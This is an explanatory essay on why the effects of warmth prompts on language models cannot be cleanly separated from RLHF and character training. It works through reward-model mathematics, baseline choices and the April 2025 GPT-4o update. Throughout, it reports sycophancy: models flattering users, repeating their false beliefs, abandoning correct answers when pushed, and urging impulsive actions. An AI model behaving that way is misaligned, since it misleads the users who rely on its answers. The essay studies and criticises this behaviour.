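# Why the effects of tone and warmth prompts are hard to separate from RLHF training in frontier models

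## Tone, warmth and the two places they come from

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can make the underlying language model warmer by giving it an instruction ("be warm and supportive") with each conversation, or by training it further until it replies warmly by default. Researchers have used both methods to test whether a friendlier model is also less accurate or agrees too readily with the user. Their results conflict, partly because nearly every model they test already has a tone from earlier training.

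*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train these models, gives an example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply says that they'll be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warmer reply first calls the situation stressful and the panic normal, then suggests one quick practice run, choosing the one or two points the audience should remember, and rest.

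The two replies alone don't show why they differ. A developer may have told the model to be supportive, the company may have trained it on so many supportive replies that it needed no instruction, or the word "panicking" may have been enough to produce the warmer reply. Lambert offers the pair as an illustration of style, but the replies also give different advice. Only the warmer one proposes picking out the main points, so if users did better after reading it, the cause might be the sympathy or the better plan.

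### What the words mean

Tone is the manner of a text (warm, neutral, cold, polite, rude) as distinct from what the text asserts.

Warmth has a more exact meaning, which AI researchers borrowed from social psychology. In the stereotype content model, a theory of how people judge strangers and groups, perceived warmth is a judgement about others' intentions, and perceived competence is a judgement about their ability to act on those intentions. Perceived warmth includes apparent friendliness, sociability and trustworthiness. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, explain the two judgements in evolutionary terms, because an animal that meets another of its kind has to determine immediately whether the other means good or ill, and then whether it can act on that intention. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy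 and increase sycophancy*, apply the idea to chatbots and define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer positive intent.

Warmth in this sense depends on what readers infer and requires no feeling in the model. One reader may find a sentence kind and another find it syrupy, so measuring warmth takes some care. A warm reply can also be false, because "trustworthiness" here means apparent good intent rather than a record of being right.

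Sycophancy is harder to define, and Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) say in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that its meaning remains contested. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition comes from Sharma and colleagues, who describe it as the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This works well for factual questions, such as naming a capital city, but less well for advice and opinions, where a model can flatter someone without stating a falsehood. A broader definition that covers both cases is agreeing with or validating a user where the facts or good judgement do not support it.

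Agreement with a user is not enough to show that a model is sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where the claim is right. It also restricts the analysis to questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which excludes cases where the model repeats an error because it has no better answer.

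An example from Isley and colleagues shows how warmth and sycophancy come apart. A user says that they like a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. Suppose that the model, without that hint, would have judged the poem to be poor. One possible reply acknowledges why the user might like the poem and goes on to say that it has important flaws. That is warm and not sycophantic. Another reply reads, in full, "I like the poem." There is no warmth in it to speak of, yet it is thoroughly sycophantic, because the user's preference reversed the verdict. (Isley and colleagues describe the friendlier manner as "receptive", meaning that it shows a willingness to engage with a view one does not share. This is narrower than warmth, but close enough for the example.)

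Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn the same intuition into a rule with three necessary conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The reply must shift toward that cue. And the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for example by making the reply lose factual grounding or omit a correction the user should have had. The curt reply about the poem meets all three. A friendly tone, by itself, does not count as a shift or as damage. Li and colleagues have tried the rule only in a pilot with 48 items, so it is not yet an established instrument. It still matters for tone research, because judging whether a reply shifted requires knowing what it would have been without the cue, and a single transcript can't show that.

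The distinction also matters to users. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 participants that independently varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral in manner and whether it adapted its stance to the user or kept its own. Adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one. If that result holds up, a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral manner may be more dangerous than a warm one, because it lacks the flattery that would alert users to the sycophancy.

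### How training gives a model a tone

A frontier model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A base model has no single tone of its own. It tends to continue an angry forum post angrily and a condolence letter gently. It also doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, which was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

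Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first of those later stages. Developers put together example conversations with good replies and continue the next-word training on them. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some of the examples' writing style.

Developers then have people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give a reply a single score for how good those people would consider it. The reward model is usually an adapted copy of the fine-tuned model.

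In the strict sense, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step that uses the reward model. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. A constraint keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. SFT pushes the model word by word toward a particular text, whereas RLHF, as Lambert points out, works on whole replies and supplies examples of what to avoid as well as what to produce.

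Much of a model's tone comes from RLHF. When two replies are equally correct, a rater has to choose between them mostly by their manner. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and credits RLHF with producing the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users have come to expect. So a tuned model, one that has finished training and is ready for release, is often fairly warm before anyone prompts it to be.

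Further training can change a base model's abilities as well as its style. Lambert thinks the well-known superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, while later training teaches it which format to use with users. But developers can apply reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to a base model and get a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a whole range of reasoning tests. This doesn't show that training for warmth changes accuracy, but we can't rule that out by assuming that later training affects only style.

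RLHF is "now just one piece of post-training", as Lambert puts it, though people still use the term for everything developers do to a base model after it has learned to predict text. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer rather than from anyone's preference, and AI feedback, where a model makes the comparisons that people used to make. They also write guidelines for how models should behave. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude was a list of principles that the model used in training to criticise and revise its own drafts, and OpenAI's Model Spec is a public statement of how its models should behave. Someone who attributes a 2026 model's warmth to RLHF usually means this whole mixture, and outsiders can rarely tell which part of it produced the warmth.

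Character training is the part of the mixture aimed most directly at tone. An earlier version of Lambert's RLHF Book chapter *Product, UX, and Model Character* defines it as crafting traits "in the manner of its response, rather than the content". There are few public accounts of how companies do it. Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes one by Amanda Askell of Anthropic. She wrote descriptions of traits that Claude should have. The model generated possible user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. The rankings then served as training data. Askell stresses that the procedure used no human data, so some of Claude's character may not come from literal human feedback.

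Lambert's lecture also gives an example of character training working as intended, changing a model's tone but not its decision to refuse. Researchers trained several personas into the same small Llama model and asked each where to buy steroids. The original refused in one short sentence, the sarcastic version refused with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring version refused and gently suggested healthier approaches. This is only one question, chosen for a lecture, so it is weak evidence about harder cases.

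### The instruction, and why it is not separate from the training

The other place tone can come from is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer or the company deploying the model. A warm instruction is a system prompt that tells the model to be warm. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and once the developer deletes it, new conversations return to the default tone.

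A warmth instruction works only because of earlier training, even though it looks like a separate cause that can be removed. A base model given the line "You are a warm and caring assistant" would just continue the text. Tuned models follow such lines because they were trained to, and the Model Spec ranks the sources of instructions by authority, with developers above users. The same training presumably also shaped how models respond to the word "warm". If the replies that raters rewarded as warm also tended to be agreeable, asking for warmth may make a model more agreeable too.

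### Three manipulations that share a name

Claims that niceness makes chatbots better or worse run together three quite different experiments.

In one kind of experiment, the user writes to the model politely ("Could you kindly tell me the capital of Australia?") or rudely ("Tell me the capital of Australia, idiot"), and the researcher checks whether the answer gets better or worse. The reply needn't become any warmer or colder. The result shows how sensitive the model is to its input, so a company can't use it to decide whether to give its chatbot a friendly persona.

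A warmth prompt is meant to change the tone of the reply while leaving the user's question unchanged. It differs from a role-play prompt, which gives the model an identity, such as a therapist or a named character. A therapist prompt may well produce warmth, but it also brings in the profession's vocabulary and habits.

Training a model to be warm changes its parameters, so it is warm even without an instruction to be. Trained warmth also seems harder to remove than prompted warmth. According to Lambert, researchers who prompted models to break character found that the models easily dropped personas set by a system prompt but kept showing the traits of trained ones.

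A single paper can study warmth from more than one source. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, separately gave the original models a warm system prompt, and also added sentences to the users' questions that expressed sadness, anger or closeness to the model. Anyone who cites their work for the claim that "warmth raises errors" has to say whether they mean the model's warmth or the user's, and, if the model's, whether it came from training or the system prompt.

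### Two comparisons called a "prompt-only baseline"

The phrase "prompt-only baseline" causes similar trouble, because researchers can use it for two different things.

"Baseline" can refer to two conditions. The default-prompt baseline is the tuned model with no system prompt or an ordinary one. Researchers compare a warm instruction against it to find out what the instruction adds. The prompt-only condition is the tuned model with a warm instruction but no further training. Researchers compare a model trained to be warm against it to find out whether the training does anything that the instruction alone would not. The warm-instructed model is therefore the one being tested in the first comparison and the baseline in the second.

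Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong by default, 23% wrong under a warm instruction, and 30% wrong after warmth training. The warm instruction raises the error rate by 3 percentage points over the default. Warmth training raises it by 10 points over the default, or 7 points over the warm instruction. A writer could report any of these three differences as the effect of warmth over a prompt baseline, so two studies with identical data could appear to disagree.

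None of the three figures explains the first 20%. Some of those errors may come from the warmth that earlier training put into the default model, which counts as zero in all of these comparisons.

So when a warm instruction changes a model's behaviour, how much of the change is due to the instruction, and how much to training that was already there? Write $E(T, p)$ for the error rate of a model with training $T$ under prompt $p$. The effect of the instruction on that model is

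$$E(T, \text{warm}) - E(T, \text{default}).$$

To find out whether training changes the instruction's effect, one must measure the same difference in a model with some other training, $T'$. If the two differences are equal, the instruction has the same effect under both trainings. If they are unequal, the instruction's effect depends on how the model was trained, which is called an interaction. There is then no unique way to divide the result between the instruction and the training, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

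Outsiders can vary $p$ freely with the most capable commercial models, but they can vary $T$ only in limited ways. A company may let customers add some fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o model that Ibrahim and colleagues used, but that training goes on top of whatever preference and character training the company has already done, which customers cannot remove.

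## How preference training shapes what a tone prompt can do

The mathematics of RLHF shows roughly how preference training changes the effect of a tone instruction. In the simplest case, training does not change how strongly the instruction pushes the model toward warmth, but it makes the visible effect much smaller. In a more realistic case, part of the push also comes from the training itself.

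### What RLHF maximises

Let $x$ stand for everything the model reads before it replies, including the system prompt, and let $y$ be a possible reply. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives that reply. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

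Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over the replies the model would write. Everything after the minus sign is the constraint that keeps the model near the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's replies. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the tuned model often writes replies the reference model would hardly ever write.

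The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the tuned model for moving away from the reference model. A high $\beta$ keeps the two close. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tuned model concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the reference model could have produced (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

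So the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

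*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior over replies and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it. In this view, preference training reweights replies the reference model could already produce, and a reply with zero probability under that model stays at zero however high its score.

The formula also applies beyond RLHF in the strict sense. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where only the source of $r$ differs. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses a mapping between language models and reward functions to train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

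### A warm reply and a plain one

Suppose a model can give a user only two replies, one warm and one plain. Under a neutral system prompt, the reference model gives the warm reply 20% of the time. An instruction to be warm raises this to 50%, an increase of 30 percentage points.

Now add preference training. Dividing the solution for the warm reply by the solution for the plain one removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

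$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{warm}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{plain}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{warm}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain}\mid x)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,\text{warm})-r(x,\text{plain})}{\beta}\right).$$

These ratios are odds, so 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a warm reply. Suppose that amount is 3 for every system prompt. Training then multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. Under the neutral prompt, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, or 83%. Under the warm instruction, they go from even to 20 to 1, or 95%. The warm instruction therefore raises the chance of a warm reply by 12 percentage points after training, compared with 30 before.

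The warmth prompt multiplies the odds of a warm response by four in both the reference model and the tuned model. The probability rises less in the tuned model because that model is already so warm by default that there is little room for an increase.

A cold instruction of equal strength divides the odds by four. It lowers the reference model from 20% to 6%, a drop of 14 points, and the tuned model from 83% to 56%, a drop of 28. Researchers testing the tuned model could therefore correctly measure a weak effect of tone prompts if they tried only a warm instruction, or a strong effect if they tried only a cold one.

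Whether training and prompt interact depends on the scale used to measure the prompt's effect. The same instruction adds 30 percentage points before training and 12 after, which is an interaction, but it adds 1.39 in log-odds both times, which is not. Researchers usually report error rates and agreement rates in percentage points, so some of the interactions they find may only reflect the fact that a rate can't exceed 100%.

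With stronger training, the effect of either instruction almost disappears. If the developer halves $\beta$, the 3 becomes a 6, and the tuned model is warm 99.0% of the time by default, 99.8% under the warm instruction and 96% under the cold one. We would then expect about two plain replies in 200 with the neutral prompt and none or one in 200 with the warm instruction, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

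Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, describe something like this in an open model, though for ability rather than tone. They told Qwen-2.5-14B to play a student who is bad at mathematics, and it still got 91% of the problems right, against 92.5% when it played a good student. They then took the difference between the model's next-word scores under that instruction and under a default system prompt, and added the difference twice more. Accuracy fell to 11%. So the instruction had probably been pushing the right way all along, without enough force to show. (The same amplification also cut the good student's accuracy to 75.5%, so some of the fall may be plain damage.)

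The ceiling affects sycophancy too, if warm replies tend to be more sycophantic. Suppose that warm replies wrongly agree with the user 30% of the time and plain replies 10% of the time. The reference model then wrongly agrees in 14% of cases by default and 20% under the warm instruction, and the tuned model in 27% and 29%. The experiment on the tuned model would correctly show that a warm instruction adds about two points of sycophancy, but it would not measure the 13 points that preference training had already added by making the default warm.

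This account is idealised. Real replies vary endlessly and can be more or less warm. Developers also never reach the exact optimum, since proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, only approximates it. The formula treats every prompt as a separate problem, whereas a real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts. If the system prompt "be warm" never came up in preference training, the tuned model's response to it comes from generalisation, which the formula doesn't cover. Companies also combine several reward signals over several rounds of training, so assuming a single reference model is a simplification too.

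### When the reward depends on the instruction

The example's least realistic assumption is that warmth earns the same reward under every system prompt. Raters and reward models are supposed to score replies on whether they follow the instructions, so the same warm reply should score higher when the prompt specifies warmth than when it specifies bluntness.

Write $L(p)$ for the log-odds of a warm reply under system prompt $p$, and $G(p)$ for the reward difference between the warm and the plain reply under that prompt, divided by $\beta$. Then $L_{\text{tuned}}(p)=L_{\text{ref}}(p)+G(p)$, and the warm instruction changes the tuned model's log-odds by

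$$\big[L_{\text{ref}}(\text{warm})-L_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral})\big]+\big[G(\text{warm})-G(\text{neutral})\big].$$

The second bracket is zero if the reward does not depend on the system prompt. If the reward is higher for responses that follow the prompt, the second bracket is positive, and preference training has produced that part of the instruction's effect.

Let $G$ stay at 3 for the neutral prompt, rise to 5 for the warm instruction and fall to 1 for the cold one. The results, with the simpler case alongside:

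| System prompt | Reference model | Tuned, reward ignores the prompt | Tuned, reward pays for obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold instruction | 6% warm | 56% | 15% |
| Neutral | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| Warm instruction | 50% | 95% | 99% |

The cold instruction now lowers the tuned model's warmth by 69 points instead of 28. The warm instruction still raises it by only 16 points because of the ceiling, but its effect in log-odds has more than doubled, from 1.39 to 3.39. About 60% of that 3.39 comes from preference training. The remaining 40% also depends partly on training, because the reference model learned during SFT to treat a system prompt as an instruction.

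Preference training can weaken the effect of a tone instruction by making the model warmer by default, and strengthen it by rewarding the model for following instructions. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between a warm and a cold instruction on the same model.

There is some evidence that rewards do depend on instructions in this way. OpenAI's Model Spec, in a line that Lambert quotes from the 2025 revision, requires the assistant to try to follow all applicable instructions, and OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec when it sets rewards. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six systems that rank replies a profile of a user's values and preferred style. When one reply fitted the values, another fitted the style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six tended to choose the reply that fitted the style, by a margin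 of about 33% on average. A stated style preference evidently changes which reply scores higher, but imperfectly. Even the best system picked the right reply only about 75% of the time when it had to find the relevant preference in a full profile, and accuracy was about 3% lower for warmth than for the other styles.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that models acquire their entire ability to change manner on instruction after pretraining. Across six open models, they report that those more heavily optimised for system prompts reacted more strongly to personas, with larger gains in safety and larger losses on a test of factual knowledge. But the models come from several developers and differ in many other ways, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

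A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that models refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But two models that had been further trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, with no safety examples, refused nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona "can only amplify behaviors that survived the training". That may be right, but a refusal rate of 0% can hide a persona's effect, just as a rate near 100% can. If the further training had made refusals unlikely enough, a persona that encouraged refusal as strongly as before would still have shown no effect.

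### Do raters and reward models favour warmth?

The example assumed that the reward favours warmth by 3. If it favoured plainness by 3 instead, the tuned model would be warm about 1% of the time by default and 5% under the warm instruction, and the cold instruction, rather than the warm one, would have almost no effect. The effect of each tone prompt therefore depends on whether real rewards favour warmth or plainness.

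The evidence on agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time across four kinds of free-form task. The paper also looked for a cause in existing human preference data, where replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The assistants are long obsolete, but the result about human choices doesn't depend on them.

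Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias makes a model worse. Take any feature $g$ of a reply, such as agreement with a false belief, and ask how much more common training makes it. For the exact solution above, the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

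(Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) The covariance is positive if, among the replies the reference model would write, those with the feature have higher exponential scores on average. Training then makes the feature more common. Because the weights are exponential, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the reference model's replies that have it. If the reference model almost never agrees with a certain falsehood, $q$ is close to 0 and training changes the rate of agreement very little.

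Shapira and colleagues study agreement, but their theorem holds for any feature, including warmth. Agreement can increase even if nobody rewards it. In the earlier example, the reward depended only on warmth, but wrong agreement still rose from 14% to 27% because agreement happened to be more common in warm replies. Raters who care only about agreement could likewise make a model warmer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. That share is worryingly high, but the reward favoured the correction on most prompts.

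Shapira and colleagues then increased the optimisation pressure by having a model write $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is close to an arithmetic consequence of the method, since they used the same score to sort the prompts and select the replies, although the replies used for sorting came from a different model. In a separate comparison that is closer to real training, a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. They admit that their theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and that real training, which has neither, could depart from its predictions.

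They also conjecture that a shared misconception should favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies than when an independent judge does. They haven't tested this, but the situation is much like that of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot, where the user who asked is always the one who rates.

The evidence on warmth itself is weaker, and some of it points the other way. Recent work has shown many stylistic biases in reward models, but most of them don't concern warmth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists a preference for longer replies, numbered lists, vague claims and technical jargon (such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure). *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from 1,000 real comparisons in which people chose the shorter reply even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and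 had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the longer reply in these cases has a bias that the raters didn't share.

In the closest thing to a direct test of warmth, Ghate and colleagues found that the systems they tested tended to choose cold, formal replies over warm ones when given no user profile. GPT-4o had written answers to questions about values, such as whether family is important, and rewritten them in different styles, so the test could separate preferences for style from preferences for content. Only two of the six systems were trained reward models of the kind developers use in RLHF, and the other four were general language models acting as judges. People who want sympathy about a presentation may also reward warmth more than people asking about values do. Still, the result is evidence against the usual claim that RLHF makes models warm because reward models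 prefer warmth.

One possible explanation is that reward models differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma ranked words. The Llama-based models leaned toward agency, which in social psychology means roughly getting things done, and the Gemma-based models leaned toward communion, roughly getting on with others. These dimensions are closely related to competence and warmth. The underlying language models already had the same leanings before they were trained to score replies. So some of the warmth that people attribute to human feedback may come from the pretraining of the language model used to build the reward model.

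*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular model families, so a model from the same family as its reward model can earn extra reward for phrasing alone. If that phrasing is warm or formal, training will favour that tone, even if no rater had a view on it.

Together, these studies are good evidence that preference training often rewards agreement, but they don't establish that it generally rewards warmth. A commercial chatbot's warm default may owe more to SFT examples, character training or user feedback than to the average reward model scoring warm replies higher. The source of the warmth doesn't affect the ceiling, but it matters a great deal for the link to sycophancy, because a model that got its warmth from traits a company wrote down needn't have also learned to agree.

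### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a tone problem in a deployed model involved changes to both training and the system prompt within a few days. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

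OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, but that OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term feedback. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several weighted reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula, OpenAI changed $r$, and replies that had scored below more honest ones began to score above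 them.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. But the mechanism is plausible and agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found in human choices. The small group of users who tried the update before launch also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried more about its change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process did not test for.

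OpenAI began the repair late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt to reduce "much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after OpenAI changed it. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes did not cause the sycophancy, and Willison added that, according to other observers, the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had earlier seemed to blame the prompt, writing that the company launched with a system message that had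 unintended effects and had since found an antidote. The new prompt was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the old model.

A new prompt fixed much of the problem and a rollback fixed the rest, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused any of it. By the log-odds equation, an instruction against flattery lowers the odds of a flattering reply whether those odds were high because of the reward, the old prompt or anything else. The success of the patch shows only that a prompt could offset some of the training.

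Separating the two contributions would require sycophancy rates for four combinations: the old and new models, each under the old and new system prompts. OpenAI published none of these rates. Users had the new model under both prompts, but they had it under the new prompt only from Sunday night until the rollback reached them on Monday or Tuesday. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts which prompt the restored model ran under. The patch also changed several things at once, removing the advice to mirror the user and adding instructions to be honest, direct and warm. If it worked as well as OpenAI says, sycophancy fell under a prompt that included a request for warmth.

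The restored model was not neutral either. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates for the annoying personality that same Sunday. If he was right, some of the problem predated the update that OpenAI removed. Comparing the two versions could show, at most, the effect of one round of training added to several earlier ones.

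### The comparison that outsiders cannot make

The ideal comparison would be with the same frontier model without its preference training, given the same system prompts. Without that model, the results of prompt experiments are consistent with quite different accounts of what happened in training.

Suppose an outsider finds that a commercial model is warm 83% of the time by default and 95% of the time under a warm instruction. Perhaps the instruction raised the reference model's rate from 20% to 50%, and preference training added 3 to the log-odds under both prompts, as in the first example. Preference training then contributed nothing to the instruction's effect in log-odds. Or perhaps the reference model was warm 50% of the time with or without the instruction, and preference training added 1.6 to the log-odds under the neutral prompt and 3 under the warm one. Preference training then produced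 the instruction's whole effect. The outsider can't tell which explanation is right by sampling more replies from the tuned model, because both predict the same replies.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to finished models but don't release versions from earlier stages of training. According to Lambert, they also make small changes to a model's personality over time, which public benchmarks often don't show. Models with the same name can therefore differ in training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, so two studies of "GPT-4o" a few months apart may have tested models with different default tones.

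Access to models from earlier training stages would help a great deal, but it would not provide a model without a tone of its own. A base model is a poor comparison because it doesn't treat a system prompt as an instruction. The SFT model does, but it has already learned a tone from its training examples. OpenAI says it takes some of these examples from existing models, which may themselves have had preference training, so a model can pick up habits from earlier models' RLHF before its own RLHF begins.

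Developers of open models publish checkpoints from intermediate stages of training, which allow a comparison across stages that is missing for closed models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 such checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects, one form of sycophancy, was largely absent from the base models but present in every model with any later training. This doesn't establish that RLHF causes the behaviour, because the later training includes SFT as well as preference optimisation, and the behaviour may begin before preference optimisation.

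## Why an ordinary prompt is not a neutral baseline

Since outsiders can't remove a commercial model's preference training, they usually compare its replies under a tone instruction with its replies under an ordinary prompt. When the prompt doesn't mention tone, the model still replies in whatever tone its developer trained into it, so those replies aren't a neutral baseline.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without a persona instruction and with several different ones. An "objective" prompt told it to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. A "hard-sycophantic" prompt told it to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy. On a benchmark in which users state opinions, the model agreed with them 54.8% of the time under the objective prompt, 71.7% with no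 persona and 89.5% under the hard-sycophantic prompt.

The hard-sycophantic prompt increased agreement by 18 percentage points over the default and by 35 over the objective prompt. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one hides how much the measured effect depends on the baseline.

The choice matters even more for what users thought. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss contested policy topics with one of four versions of the model (the fourth was a milder sycophantic one). Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the default and the two sycophantic versions about the same. With only the default and a sycophantic version to compare, a researcher would have concluded that users don't reward sycophancy. With only the objective and a sycophantic version, the same researcher would have concluded that they do. (There were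 only about 50 people per version, so the study could have missed small differences.)

### Four candidates

Researchers studying the effect of a warm instruction can compare it with at least four baselines, and each comparison measures something different.

| Baseline | What the difference from a warm instruction estimates |
|---|---|
| Empty system prompt | What the instruction adds to the tone the developer trained in |
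| "You are a helpful assistant" | What changes when a request for warmth replaces a generic role |
| The product's own hidden prompt | What a request for warmth adds to the trained tone and the company's written instructions together |
| An instruction to be plain | How far apart two tones are that the model can produce on request |

When a developer leaves the system prompt blank, the model may still receive one. Open models come with a chat template, which formats the conversation before the model reads it and can insert a system prompt of its own. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, recommend that researchers record the template and the system instructions and mark which settings they left at the default.

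"You are a helpful assistant" is probably the most popular baseline prompt. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) uses it and calls it a neutral frame, meaning one without a persona. The term is fair in that sense, but the prompt still asks the model to be helpful, and "assistant" is the role that the later stages of training taught the model to play.

The exact wording can also matter. Dong and colleagues wrote the same formatting instructions in five ways and gave them to Qwen-2.5-7B. Under strict scoring, the model followed between 56.8% and 63.8% of the instructions, depending on the wording. Tone may be less sensitive to wording than formatting is, but if rewording can move a result by seven points, a three-point difference between one warm prompt and one ordinary prompt is weak evidence that warmth had an effect.

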